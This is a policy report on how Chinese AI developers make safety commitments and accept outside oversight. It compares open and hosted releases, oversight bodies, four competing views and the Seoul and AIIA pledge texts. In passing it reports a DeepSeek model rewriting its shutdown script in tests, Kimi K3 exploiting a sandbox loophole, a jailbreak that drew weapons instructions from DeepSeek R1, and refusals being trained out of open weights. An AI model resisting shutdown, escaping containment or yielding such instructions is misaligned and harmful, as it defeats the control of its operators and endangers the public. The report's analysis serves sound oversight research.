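# Safety commitments and outside oversight among Chinese AI developers

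## The developers, the outside bodies and what oversight means

Chinese companies make many of the most capable AI models that anyone can download. Like their American competitors, they have made safety commitments, which are public promises about how they will test their models, secure them and disclose their dangers. These promises usually have no legal force. Some companies also write a safety framework, a policy that sets out which abilities of a model count as dangerous, how the company tests for them and what it does when it finds them. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted twelve companies worldwide that published or updated a framework in 2025, and found that most risk management was still voluntary.

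The dangers in question are severe. According to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026), DeepSeek, the best known of the Chinese developers, named four in a policy of 3 December 2026: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, where a system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot reliably stop it. These concerns centre on frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available at the time. External oversight means advice, testing, audit or supervision by a body the developer does not control.

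### The developers

Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond DeepSeek*, counted more than a dozen Chinese organisations that release powerful models openly. On Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote on competing answers, 22 models from five Chinese developers ranked above the best open American model in December 2025. The companies vary widely in size. Alibaba can draw on its own cloud business and maintains a range of models, while DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) have less computing power and concentrate on one flagship each. Alibaba and Tencent have both invested in Moonshot and Z.ai.

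| Developer | Type of company | Main models | Best models downloadable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | AI company spun out of a hedge fund | DeepSeek V and R series | Yes (V4, 2026) |
| Alibaba | Large technology company | Qwen | No (Qwen4-Max, November 2026); smaller versions promised |
| Z.ai | AI company spun out of Tsinghua University | GLM | Not yet (GLM-5.4, November 2026); the earlier GLM-5.3 is |
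| Moonshot | AI start-up | Kimi | Yes (Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026) |
| ByteDance | Large technology company | Doubao | Flagships closed, some other models open (2025) |
| Tencent | Large technology company | Hunyuan, or Hy | Yes (Hy4, November 2026) |
| Baidu | Large technology company | Ernie | Some (Ernie 4.5, June 2025) |
| MiniMax | AI company | MiniMax | Promised for its new model (August 2026) |
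| StepFun | AI company | Step | Open releases (2025) |
| Xiaomi | Electronics maker | MiMo | Yes (MiMo-V2.6-Pro, September 2026) |

By the end of 2026, it was no longer reliably true that Chinese developers released the weights of their best models and American developers did not. Moonshot still fits that pattern. In November it published the full weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the largest open model in the world according to People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026). Tencent (2026) launched Hy4 on 4 November and promised to release the weights and system cards (documents on a model's abilities, tests and limits) later. It released the weights on 20 November, according to TechNode's *Tencent releases Hy4 model weights with million-token context* (2026).

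Alibaba became less open within a few months. In August it announced that it would open Qwen3.8-Max, then its most powerful model, Zhang's *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models* (2026) reported. In November it withheld the weights of the successor, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals*. Z.ai's approach falls between these two. It offered GLM-5.4 to subscribers first and planned to give other companies' software access after a safety assessment and release the weights later still, Yicai's *智谱：GLM-5.4向GLM Coding Plan全量用户开放* (2026) reported on 23 November. Z.ai gave no date for the weights, and Xataka's *China se hizo un hueco regalando sus modelos de IA* suggests that there is a commercial motive behind the official safety argument, because users who know GLM well will now pay for it. Outsiders cannot easily distinguish the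 two motives, since both produce the same delay.

### What open weights change

A model's weights are the numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that determine how it turns input into output. A developer that releases open weights publishes these numbers for anyone to download, run and alter. People often call this "open source", but Meinhardt and colleagues note that many think the term should also require releasing the training data and code, which few developers share.

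A hosted model runs on the developer's computers, so the developer can screen questions and answers with separate filters, watch for suspicious accounts, cut off a user or quickly withdraw the model. The developer has none of these controls over a copy that someone downloads and runs on their own computers. Xataka gives the example of the financial company Revolut, which had 2,000 engineers programming with GLM-5.3 on its own servers. If Z.ai found a dangerous flaw in that model, it could publish a warning and a corrected version, but it could not switch off Revolut's copy or any other downloaded copy.

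A downloaded model keeps its training to refuse certain requests, but anyone who has the weights can train it further and remove the refusals. For this reason, *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on how to release open models, treats a released model as impossible to contain. The online service's filters are not part of the download. According to 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, DeepSeek acknowledges in its December policy that released models lack these filters and that it has less control over them after release. It therefore undertakes to test every model meant for open release with the filters removed.

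A safety result for a hosted service can make the downloadable version of a model look much safer than it is. Concordia AI, a research group in Beijing and Singapore, tested whether a DeepSeek model would try to rewrite the script meant to shut it down. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), the model did so 40 per cent of the time without the provider's guardrails and 12 per cent of the time with them. The test covered only one behaviour of one model under test conditions.

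Oversight matters most before a model is released, because afterwards neither the company nor the government can recall it. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, makes this point about Beijing's own control. People also adapt the copies into new models. Meinhardt and colleagues report that in September 2025, models adapted from Chinese ones made up 63 per cent of all new adapted models on Hugging Face, the main download site. The original developer has no practical way to test them all.

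A licence can restore a little control. Xataka reports that Z.ai dropped the permissive MIT licence for GLM-5.3 and required a security review of providers with revenue above $10 billion. That may work on large cloud companies, but it does nothing to stop criminals.

Openness also helps oversight because outsiders can inspect how the model behaves, and DeepSeek uses this as an argument for its own approach. A university group can run an open model without an invitation, and the company cannot revoke the group's access halfway through. But the group cannot learn from the weights which tests the company ran in-house, what it found or why it decided to release the model.

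### Five kinds of outside oversight

Arrangements called oversight differ greatly in what the outsider can do. Advisory bodies have the least formal power, because the recipient may ignore their opinion. The *International AI Safety Report* has an advisory panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, including China. Its members comment on the draft, and the writers decide what goes in. A company could set up a similar panel. DeepSeek's ethics committee is not one, because its members come from the company's own teams and, by 刘's account, outside experts join only when the company thinks it necessary.

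An outsider can also rate a company from public material. In October 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies and found published safety-test results for 3.6 per cent of them, according to Actualno's *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*. Such ratings require few resources and can cover many companies. But they measure disclosure, so a company that tests thoroughly and publishes nothing will score the same as one that never tested.

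Testing without the developer's cooperation avoids that problem, because the tester examines the model itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's main AI testing body, published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models in September 2025. According to Meinhardt and colleagues, CAISI found that many leading models performed differently under independent checks than in their developers' own reports. Such testing is much easier with open weights, because testers of a closed model have to use the developer's service and accept its filters and terms of use. Tests of either kind of model normally happen after its public release.

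If a developer gives an outside tester access to a model before release, the tester can find problems while there is still time to fix them. The British government's institute and its American counterpart, CAISI's predecessor, tested OpenAI's o1 this way in 2024. But the tester depends on the developer, which chooses who gets access and for how long, and may have a say in what the tester publishes.

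An outside body can compel a developer to act only if it has legal power. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main regulator of public AI services, has that power. Mint describes this as a basic difference from the United States, because the Chinese government imposes a number of safeguards itself instead of waiting for companies to volunteer them. But a regulator can enforce only what its rules cover, and Actualno notes that until recently Chinese rules mostly covered public online services inside the country. Such rules are poorly suited to model weights on an international download site.

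These arrangements can't be ranked simply from bad to good, because a powerful regulator that checks a chatbot for forbidden content may learn less about the risk that it could help with biological weapons than an uninvited tester who asks relevant questions.

### Who the outside bodies are

Eight Chinese bodies come up repeatedly in the record. "State-backed" here means a body has government support or sponsorship but is not part of the government.

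| Body | Status | What it is | Main kind of oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAC | State | Main regulator of public AI services | Legal supervision |
| TC260 | State | National committee that writes AI security standards and the AI Safety Governance Framework | Advice, through standards and guidance |
| CAICT (China Academy of Information and Communications Technology) | State | Think tank and testing body under the industry ministry | Testing with the developer's cooperation |
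| AIIA (Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance) | State-backed | Industry body behind the 2024 AI Safety Commitments | Advice |
| CnAISDA (China AI Safety and Development Association) | State-backed | Network presented as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes | Advice |
| Shanghai AI Lab | State-backed | Research laboratory that also builds models | Advice, through a risk framework |
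| Beijing-AISI | State-backed | Beijing research institute for AI safety and governance | Advice |
| Concordia AI | Private | Safety research group that tests models and reports on China | Testing without cooperation |

The boundaries are less clear in practice. The CAC has been slow to issue new binding law since its rules on generative AI, and Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that it maintains its influence through TC260's updates to the framework. The framework's guidance can be thin. In the second version, from 2025, TC260 warned that open models would make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones, but the Carnegie Endowment (2025) found the proposed remedy unsatisfying, though it considered the warning significant. A third version followed in September 2026.

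CAICT both runs the secretariat of the AIIA, the industry's alliance, and conducts its own tests of the industry's products. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes how companies register for CAICT's safety assessments. The assessments are therefore cooperative by design, but registration alone does not show that a test took place before release. CnAISDA is more of a convener, and in 2025 it hosted the first plenary on AI safety at the World AI Conference, China's largest AI gathering, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*.

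Concordia AI runs the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which it describes as an effort to evaluate models independently. It launched the platform's second version in July 2026. It also wrote a risk management framework with Shanghai AI Lab, and DeepSeek cites that framework's red lines (risk levels that a model must not reach) in its December policy. Concordia AI, the only private body in the group, therefore helped write a standard that DeepSeek cites and also tests DeepSeek's models. This overlap does not discredit its results, but few organisations are involved in this work.

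The CAC shares legal power with other parts of the government. CNAS, citing Reuters, writes that the Commerce Ministry called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai in July 2026 to discuss limits on overseas access to their most advanced models. Nearly every body in the table is independent of the developers, but far fewer are independent of the government, which also wants those developers to succeed.

### Capability lag

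Capability lag is how many months or years a developer's best model is behind the world's best on a stated measure. If an American model first reaches a score in March and a Chinese model matches it in September, the lag on that test is six months.

The estimated gap between Chinese and American models depends heavily on the measure. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* collected estimates that put Chinese models three to nine months behind on general benchmarks, which combine tests of reasoning, coding and knowledge. Yet on Chatbot Arena in December 2025, the best Chinese models tied for first place with the best American ones. Chatbot Arena relies on users' votes, which reward pleasant and useful answers, and a model can give such answers without matching its rivals on hard problems. Scores also change when the makers of an index revise its contents.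 One recent revision set Chinese models back slightly even though the models had not changed.

Cyber skill should be measured separately, and Tom's Hardware singles it out as an area where recent Chinese models fall short. Part of this apparent lag may be a safety measure, however, as Alibaba and Tencent have released models with deliberately reduced ability to attack computer systems, according to Actualno.

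Computing power, by contrast, is a resource that developers use to build and run models. A shortage of advanced chips can delay a developer's next model while its current one remains competitive, and there is no fixed rate for converting a chip shortage into months behind. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian complains that American debate confuses such resources with the capabilities they are supposed to produce.

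The choice of measure now affects how DeepSeek releases its models. Under its December policy, it compares each new model with the strongest open model and with leading closed ones, separately for each area of risk. The conditions for release become stricter as the model catches up. A model could therefore trail the frontier in biology but still face the strictest rules because of its cyber skill.

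## Four views of how Chinese developers treat safety

DeepSeek's December policy can support four accounts of how Chinese developers treat safety. It could be a sign that the Chinese and American industries are converging, since American companies published similar documents first. It is also a promise that DeepSeek has not yet kept or broken. Its red lines come from a framework that the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab helped write, which might mean that state institutions matter more than any company's goodwill. And DeepSeek's conditions tighten only as its models catch up with the best, which fits the view that developers start to worry about danger when they get close to it.

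### Convergence

Scott Singer, who co-directs the Carnegie Endowment's work on Chinese AI, argued early that Chinese developers were converging with Western ones, in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (2025). He first pointed to the safety pledges that companies had signed. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed the AI Safety Commitments of the AIIA, the industry alliance. The text closely resembled the pledges that mostly Western developers had made at a summit in Seoul that May. Z.ai was the only Chinese frontier developer to sign in Seoul, but after the December signing, most companies that build powerful generative models had signed at least one of the two pledges.

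Singer also based his argument on who backed the Chinese text. CAICT, which announced it, belongs to the industry ministry, and China's rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes built on recommendations from the alliance's working groups in 2019 and 2020. He concluded that developers in both countries were coming to agree on the need for safeguards, and that their agreement could support an informal international standard while the two governments made little progress. The history of those earlier rules is the best argument for this view, because it shows how a promise without legal force can become a binding rule.

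Singer's claim is about promises, and he pointed out that the Seoul pledges differ greatly from the Chinese text. The pledges centre on red lines and what a company will do if a model crosses one, while the Chinese text focuses more on data security, infrastructure and open-source releases. He suggested that Beijing, which was counting on AI for economic growth, may have found red lines too restrictive.

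Much of the later support for convergence comes from people outside the companies. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo by an American AI safety group, collects encouraging statements by Xi Jinping, other officials and scientists such as Andrew Yao, who warned that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people". It quotes nobody from a company that builds the leading models, and Beijing makes discouraging statements too. When American executives called for slower development in September 2026, China's foreign ministry complained of "fearmongering", according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. In the same article, Brian Tse, the founder of Concordia AI, said that Chinese and American experts "largely agree on AI risks" but differ in how they frame and rank them. He may well be right, but experts do not decide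 when companies such as Alibaba release their models.

Practices have also converged somewhat. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes how Shanghai AI Lab tested models for severe risks in 2025 with methods close to British and American ones, and used the British institute's testing software. But according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly rating of AI companies by outside experts, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached a red line. If Chinese companies copy American practices, the two industries could converge on a lower standard than Singer had in mind.

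If a Chinese company published rules like those of its Western rivals but ignored them when they would delay or block an important release, that would be evidence against convergence.

### Promises without proof

In December 2025, DeepSeek released its V3.2 model with a system card that mentioned no pre-release safety tests. In Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*, Shakeel Hashim acknowledged that the company might have run such tests and kept the results to itself, "but we have no way to know".

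His complaint covers most of the second view. A company gives up almost nothing by signing a safety commitment. Published results or outside checks could show that it kept its word, but Chinese developers have rarely provided either. People who hold this view conclude that the promises deserve little weight until developers provide such evidence.

SemiAnalysis gave the broadest support for the second premise. It found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with public tests of dangerous capabilities covering cyberattacks, biology and loss of control, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. SemiAnalysis acknowledged that companies could have tested privately.

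The reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's index used the harshest words. They found that Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek had no published safety framework, and the index's advice to all three includes the phrase "complete passivity". The phrase refers only to leaving everything to government guidance as a strategy for controlling highly advanced AI, and the index credits Z.ai with some safety research. The advice is worded identically for all three companies, which suggests that the reviewers were objecting to how China divides responsibility between company and state as much as to anything a particular company had done. The seven reviewers included Zeng Yi, the founding dean of Beijing-AISI, but the Future of Life Institute keeps individual grades confidential and does not say who used the phrase.

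The view is most persuasive about open weights, because nobody can recall them once they are released and outsiders have good reason to ask whether the company checked for dangers first. Hashim thought V3.2 was probably not capable enough to be dangerous, but he worried that some later model would be and that nobody would find out in time.

The two main pieces of evidence for this view are now somewhat old. The index's reviewers used material up to 3 June 2026, and SemiAnalysis counted releases up to 15 September. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that in the autumn Tencent published an 81-page system card for Hy4 with independent evaluations of frontier risks, which Thorbecke calls a first for a major Chinese AI company. DeepSeek also commissioned an outside assessment of whether its V4 Pro could escape human control. Such evaluations are the right kind of evidence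 against the view, but there are not yet many of them. If several companies regularly published outside tests for severe risks by the day of release, including tests with embarrassing results, it would be hard to keep saying that the promises lack proof. Thorbecke welcomes the change but doubts that it will be enough.

### State-led oversight

In 2023 Chinese companies held back their chatbots for months while the CAC, the main regulator, finished its rules on generative AI. Several major products came out after the rules took effect that August. CNA cites the delay as proof that Beijing can hold back a technology when officials think governance has fallen behind. Few voluntary pledges, if any, appear to have delayed a whole industry's products at once.

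On the third view, people should look to regulation for oversight in China. Developers there answer to regulators through legal duties, standards and security assessments, so they have less need to invite outside scrutiny. Much of this supervision is not public. For instance, CAICT tests models every quarter but does not publish scores by company, according to ChinAI's *Abandoned?*. Counting published frameworks and voluntary tests therefore understates how much supervision there is.

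Two American analysts come close to this position. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) collects impressions from China's largest AI conference, held in Shanghai in July. In it, Paul Triolo argues that Beijing is assembling a network of laboratories, standards bodies and research institutes instead of a single agency, so foreigners who kept asking where China's AI safety institute was may have been asking the wrong question. Kendra Schaefer, who leads technology policy research at the consultancy Trivium, says in *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* (Trivium China Podcast) that Beijing takes AI risk seriously and plans a good deal of regulation, but rejects the premise that China's own progress is the problem.

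ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Safety Money Problem* adds a practical reason why the state leads. Chinese rules on philanthropy make it hard to fund independent organisations, so people who want to work on AI safety full-time struggle to find paid jobs. China's lack of groups like those that test models in London or San Francisco may therefore have little to do with how worried people there are about AI.

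The supervision is weak in what it covers. Alvin Graylin, Triolo's co-author, reports that contacts close to the regulators said "safety" meant security and control of information, with comparatively little attention to chemical or biological misuse. Triolo found little public evidence that Shanghai AI Lab, the most technically capable tester in the network, has legal power to demand a company's model before release. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) reports that CnAISDA, China's counterpart to foreign safety institutes, did not then appear to be set up to test models and that its main job was to represent China abroad.

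One public dispute tested the view fairly directly. *Nature* ran an opinion piece arguing that China leads the world in AI governance, and a scientist quoted in the journal had called DeepSeek the most regulated AI company in the world. Lingua Sinica's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?* replied that researchers at the China Media Project had used a simple, well-known trick to jailbreak DeepSeek's R1 model, which within about five minutes gave them accurate instructions for making explosives and anthrax. The researchers note that jailbreaking remains a problem for models everywhere, though OpenAI had long since blocked this trick.

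The experiment does not show what officials tested before R1's release. If a model turned out to have passed every state assessment without any of them covering weapons or cyberattacks, the third view would be hard to defend, because China's oversight, though extensive, would be focused on other matters.

### Lag

Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, stated the fourth view in September 2026, when reporters asked him about American calls to slow AI development. According to The Standard's *Huawei's Xu says Chinese AI not powerful enough yet to see frontier*, he said American developers have so much computing power that perhaps only they know how advanced their models are, and that they may perceive risks Chinese developers cannot. Chinese companies might therefore need to speed up, he said, until they "could also feel the risks". Huawei later published a fuller version of his answer, in which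 Xu added that Chinese developers might then feel the same way as the leading American ones, according to 凤凰网's *华为徐直军回应“美国同行呼吁放缓AI开发* (2026).

A second premise is that developers behind the frontier have less capacity for safety work. Several people in Shanghai told Graylin that American chip limits leave Chinese developers with fewer resources for testing, and that companies short of resources are more likely to cut corners. If developers who are behind have both less reason and less capacity to work on severe risks, they can be expected to do more of this work as they catch up.

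DeepSeek's release rules follow the same logic. According to 刘, a model that trails the best open models needs only to pass the applicable safety assessments, while one that matches the frontier must stay a comfortable margin below the red lines. This makes sense if a weaker model adds little to the harm people can already do with existing ones.

Xu's advice to speed up is separate from his prediction and less convincing. A company that races forward in order to feel the risks will get its warning only when the danger arrives. Huawei also stands to gain from such a race, because it is China's main domestic supplier of the computing equipment required. But people without that interest also support his factual premise, including, as Stan (2026) reports in *‘Speed up their pace’*, an Oxford researcher.

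Even so, Chinese developers already have some of the experience that Xu thinks they lack. According to an American security firm cited in The Korea Times' *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026), Moonshot's Kimi K3 exploited a loophole in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, during cybersecurity testing. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, also co-wrote a paper warning that the behaviour of AI agents can be "untrustworthy", according to the same article. The argument about means has a problem too. American chip controls do not restrict Elon Musk's xAI, yet the Future of Life Institute's reviewers graded it below both Z.ai and Alibaba.

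The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* presents the most awkward case for the lag view. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 had come within a few months of the best American models in capability but remained far behind them on safety. People who favour the lag view can reasonably reply that safety work takes time and follows capability after a delay. But unless they set a limit on that delay, no result could count against their view. Their prediction should count as failed if a Chinese company matched the frontier on a stated measure for a year and tested and disclosed no more than before.

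The Chinese government may follow a similar pattern. A Carnegie Endowment study (2025) describes Chinese AI policy as a cycle that depends mainly on economic growth and the leadership's confidence in the country's technology. DeepSeek's rise restored that confidence while the economy stayed weak, the first time since 2017 that the two had moved in opposite directions. Catching up in AI may therefore do less to tighten policy than Xu's argument suggests.

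### Where the views are compatible

The convergence and promises-without-proof views can both be true, and *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* argues for something like both. It finds that Chinese developers and researchers have begun to adapt safety measures from abroad, but that as of 2025 none of the Chinese companies that had signed the Seoul pledges had fulfilled them. Compliance was also patchy elsewhere. Companies often copy the form of a practice before adopting its substance, and some never adopt the substance.

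The state can also supervise a company closely while the public learns very little. *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* (Colville) describes how Z.ai took down its public list of software flaws found by its GLM-5.3 model and announced that it would publish future findings through state vulnerability databases. Since 2025, Chinese rules have also required companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities, but not to the public. American federal law does not guarantee public disclosure either, but OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed several incidents in 2026. An official at a Chinese ministry might therefore be well informed about Z.ai's models while a researcher in London knows less than before, and the two could honestly describe oversight in China quite differently.

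The lag view is mostly about timing, so it combines easily with the others. Graylin, for example, reports both that Chinese developers treat safety as complying with the rules and that they are short of computing power for testing.

The views lead to conflicting predictions. If lag is the main cause, companies will do more as their models improve, even without new rules. If the state is the main cause, change will come when Beijing issues a rule, whether the gap is three months or nine. Sceptics of the promises expect more documents like DeepSeek's and few outside checks on whether companies follow them.

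### Why each side distrusts the other's proof

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as evidence. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (2026), Dong Ting, who teaches at Tsinghua University, uses Anthropic's Mythos model to explain why evidence that satisfies one government does not convince the other. Anthropic first gave access only to selected institutions and presented this as responsible caution. But Anthropic is American, American institutions had largely written the standards for judging such a model, and she argues that access followed geopolitical camps more closely than safety records. To Beijing, an evaluation system based on closed American models therefore looks inseparable from the interests of the companies that make them.

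The US government, by contrast, complains that nobody outside has verified Chinese developers' public safety pledges. Dong concedes that unverified pledges offer little reassurance, however sincere. Each government's distrust then reinforces the other's.

Dong thinks it is wrong to insist, as people often do, that the two countries rebuild trust before they cooperate. During the Cold War, the superpowers used seismic monitoring, satellite images and inspections so that neither had to rely on the other's good intentions. For AI, she wants third parties to run repeatable tests of a model's most troubling abilities before its release. After release, tamper-evident records would show which model ran, what tools it used and what it did. Cryptography could let an outsider confirm parts of this without seeing the weights or the data.

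Governments would still have political disputes about where to draw the red lines and where the test data came from, and a model may behave differently when it detects a test. For these reasons she wants verification to be continuous and jointly designed.

Dong's examples are nearly all American, but her standard is just as demanding for Chinese developers. Neither a signed commitment nor a quarterly test whose scores stay with CAICT would meet it. She shares the distrust of American criteria that makes the state-led view attractive in Beijing, but she agrees with the sceptics that a promise is not enough. Open weights would make the repeatable tests she wants easier to run but the records she wants harder to keep, because anyone running a downloaded copy can turn off the record-keeping. She names no third party that both governments would accept.

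### The questions that divide them

Six factual questions separate the four views.

- **Did companies keep the promises they signed?** If they did, Singer's signatures meant something. If they did not, it matters whether Western signatories did any better.
- **Do companies restrict their own releases?** A company that delays a model or withholds its weights gives up something of value, so its conduct is better evidence than a policy document, unless the motive was commercial.
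- **Does state testing reach severe risks?** The state-led view depends on this more than on the number of rules or agencies.
- **Do outsiders get access?** Tencent and DeepSeek have brought in outside evaluators. It matters who chose them, what they could examine, whether they saw the model before its release and whether they were free to publish a bad result.
- **Where does the money go?** Spending on safety staff and computing time could show whether developers treat safety as more than compliance, and whether a shortage of chips is a real obstacle or a convenient excuse.
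- **Does engagement rise as the gap closes?** To answer this, one has to compare the same company at different distances from the frontier and allow for new rules that arrived in the meantime. Otherwise a change that Beijing ordered could look like one that came from catching up.

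## Joint safety commitments and whether they were kept

The Seoul commitments are the easiest to check of the joint promises that Chinese developers have signed, because they came with a deadline. On 21 May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to them, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and one Chinese company, Z.ai. The full text is in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in an online archive of AI laws and policies. Each company promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks before the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025.

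The UK government emphasised in its press release that companies "including from China and the UAE" had promised, in extreme cases, to hold back a model whose risks they could not sufficiently reduce. Only one Chinese company signed, though the organisers had hoped for more. Singer reports that they approached Chinese companies before the summit, and he does not take the low turnout as proof that the companies lacked interest.

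In January 2025 Singer hoped that more Chinese developers would sign in time for the Paris summit. MiniMax and the Beijing start-up 01.ai joined on 7 February, days before the summit, together with the American companies Nvidia and Magic, according to the regulatory news service MLex (2025). That made twenty signatories, three of them Chinese. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists no additions after that date. Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Tencent are not on the list.

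### The Chinese alternative

Most of those companies instead signed a Chinese text, the AIIA's AI Safety Commitments of December 2024, which had seventeen initial signatories. Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance (through its cloud business, Volcano Engine), DeepSeek, MiniMax, Tencent and Z.ai signed, but Moonshot, StepFun and Xiaomi did not. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024) lists the signatories under their registered names, so DeepSeek appears as "DeepQuest" and MiniMax as "Shanghai Xiyu".

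Five more companies had joined by July 2025: the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the telecoms equipment maker ZTE, and the security companies Sangfor and Qi An-Xin. CAICT still counted 22 signatories in January 2026, so by that count Moonshot had not signed the Chinese text. It had not signed the Seoul text either.

Many of the 22 do not build frontier models. The first seventeen included China Mobile, the security company 360 and SenseTime, which is best known for image recognition. The AIIA needed wording that would suit a telecom operator as well as DeepSeek, which may be one reason so much of the text is about protecting data and servers.

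Singer sees the Chinese text as an example of Beijing's habit of giving an idea Chinese roots before accepting the foreign version. Beijing launched its own Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before it signed the British-led Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in November 2023. For the government, then, the domestic text was a step towards the international one, but few companies took the same step. Of the seventeen original AIIA signatories, only Z.ai, MiniMax and 01.ai have signed both the Chinese and international texts.

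### The two texts side by side

Both texts include red-teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a model to find its faults.

| Matter | Seoul commitments | AIIA commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Only general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones | AI models in general, with special testing priorities for large ones |
| Testing | Before release and, where appropriate, before and during training; aimed at severe risks | Before each release or update; aimed at reasoning, decisions and use in fields such as healthcare, finance and law |
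| Risk thresholds | Levels of intolerable risk, with reasons and concrete examples | "Realistic" risk baselines |
| Conditions for not releasing | No development or release if the company cannot keep risks below its thresholds | None |
| Security | Protection of unreleased weights from hackers and insiders | Encryption, access controls, checks on training data, test break-ins, emergency plans |
| Open releases | No specific clause | "Appropriate" safety measures |
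| Transparency | A published framework and a public account of how the company applies it, with some exceptions | Public information about safety measures, abilities, limits and risks |
| Outside scrutiny | External red-teaming, and an account of how outsiders take part, if they do | General acceptance of oversight by "all stakeholders" |
| Deadline | Paris summit, February 2025 | None |

The two testing clauses look similar, but a company could satisfy the Chinese one without learning anything about severe risks. For example, it could red-team a new model for a month before release to see whether it gives bad medical advice or misreads contracts. This would cover two of the fields the AIIA names, and the company would not have to test whether the model could help someone make a pathogen, a question that a Seoul signatory can hardly avoid. The Chinese clause is stricter in one respect, because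 it explicitly covers updates as well as new models.

The biggest difference is what signatories promise to do if a model proves too risky. Seoul signatories promise to decide how much risk would be intolerable, explain how they chose that level, check how close their models are to it, apply safeguards, and estimate the risk that remains. If that risk is still too high, they must not go ahead. AIIA signatories promise to set baselines and to have procedures for finding and reducing risks, but they do not promise to stop. The Chinese wording, which CAICT reused in 2025, is closer to "baselines that suit actual needs" than to "realistic" ones, so each company can decide what its needs are.

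The Chinese text addresses open weights better than the Seoul text does. The security clauses agreed in Seoul are meant to prevent the theft of unreleased weights, so they don't help when a company releases its weights openly. The promise not to release a dangerous model would presumably cover such a release, but the Seoul text doesn't address the loss of control over copies that follows. The AIIA text has a clause for open-source projects, but it is short, and a company could call almost any precaution "appropriate".

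The Seoul text's provisions on outsiders are also weaker than they first appear. Companies must explain how, "if at all", governments, academics and others take part in assessing risks, so a company could comply with that clause by stating that no outsiders do. Companies should consider independent evaluators' results only "as appropriate". The signatories separately affirm external red-teaming as good practice, while no AIIA clause gives outsiders a similar role in testing models.

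The definition of frontier AI in the Seoul text could matter a great deal in China. The commitments apply only to models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so a company whose best model is six months behind could argue that they don't apply to it. This would be an odd argument from a company that chose to sign, and it would undermine the purpose of the commitments, since a model's dangerous abilities remain dangerous after a rival moves ahead. The Seoul wording still allows the argument, while the AIIA's does not.

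### The 2025 framework

CAICT presented a revised Chinese text, the China AI Safety Commitments Framework, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, together with Tsinghua University, Shanghai AI Lab and a state research institute for the electronics industry. Concordia AI compared it with the original and found the first five commitments unchanged. The sixth, on research, now includes a promise to prevent risks in "frontier fields" and to study how people might abuse AI in high-risk situations. A new seventh commitment covers international cooperation, including the exchange of experience in assessing and reducing risks.

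The addition of frontier risks is a limited advance. Concordia AI notes that the new text does not define these risks and no longer mentions AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) or robots. In 2024 the signatories had promised to study "uncontrollable elements" in such systems, which was the closest the AIIA came to naming loss of control. The version that CAICT published in 2025 has no equivalent phrase, and its new wording is mainly about abuse, meaning harm that people do with AI. A company may still read "frontier fields" broadly enough to include loss of control, but the text does not require that reading.

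CAICT's head, Yu Xiaohui, warned at the same session that advanced AI could be misused for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but the text his institute launched that afternoon mentions none of these weapons.

### Was DeepSeek missing?

AI Frontiers called DeepSeek "conspicuously absent" from this second round of commitments. It would be a bad sign if DeepSeek had signed in 2024 and then refused in 2025, when the text began to cover frontier risks. The counterargument is that DeepSeek could not have refused, because the 2025 text described future work and was not yet open for signature.

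The documents support part of this reply. The framework is more than a work plan, since it has seven commitments and calls itself a code of conduct. But CnAISDA's members, who launched it, are research institutions. CAICT published the text without a list of companies, and said only that it would next work with "signatory companies" to implement it through disclosure and testing.

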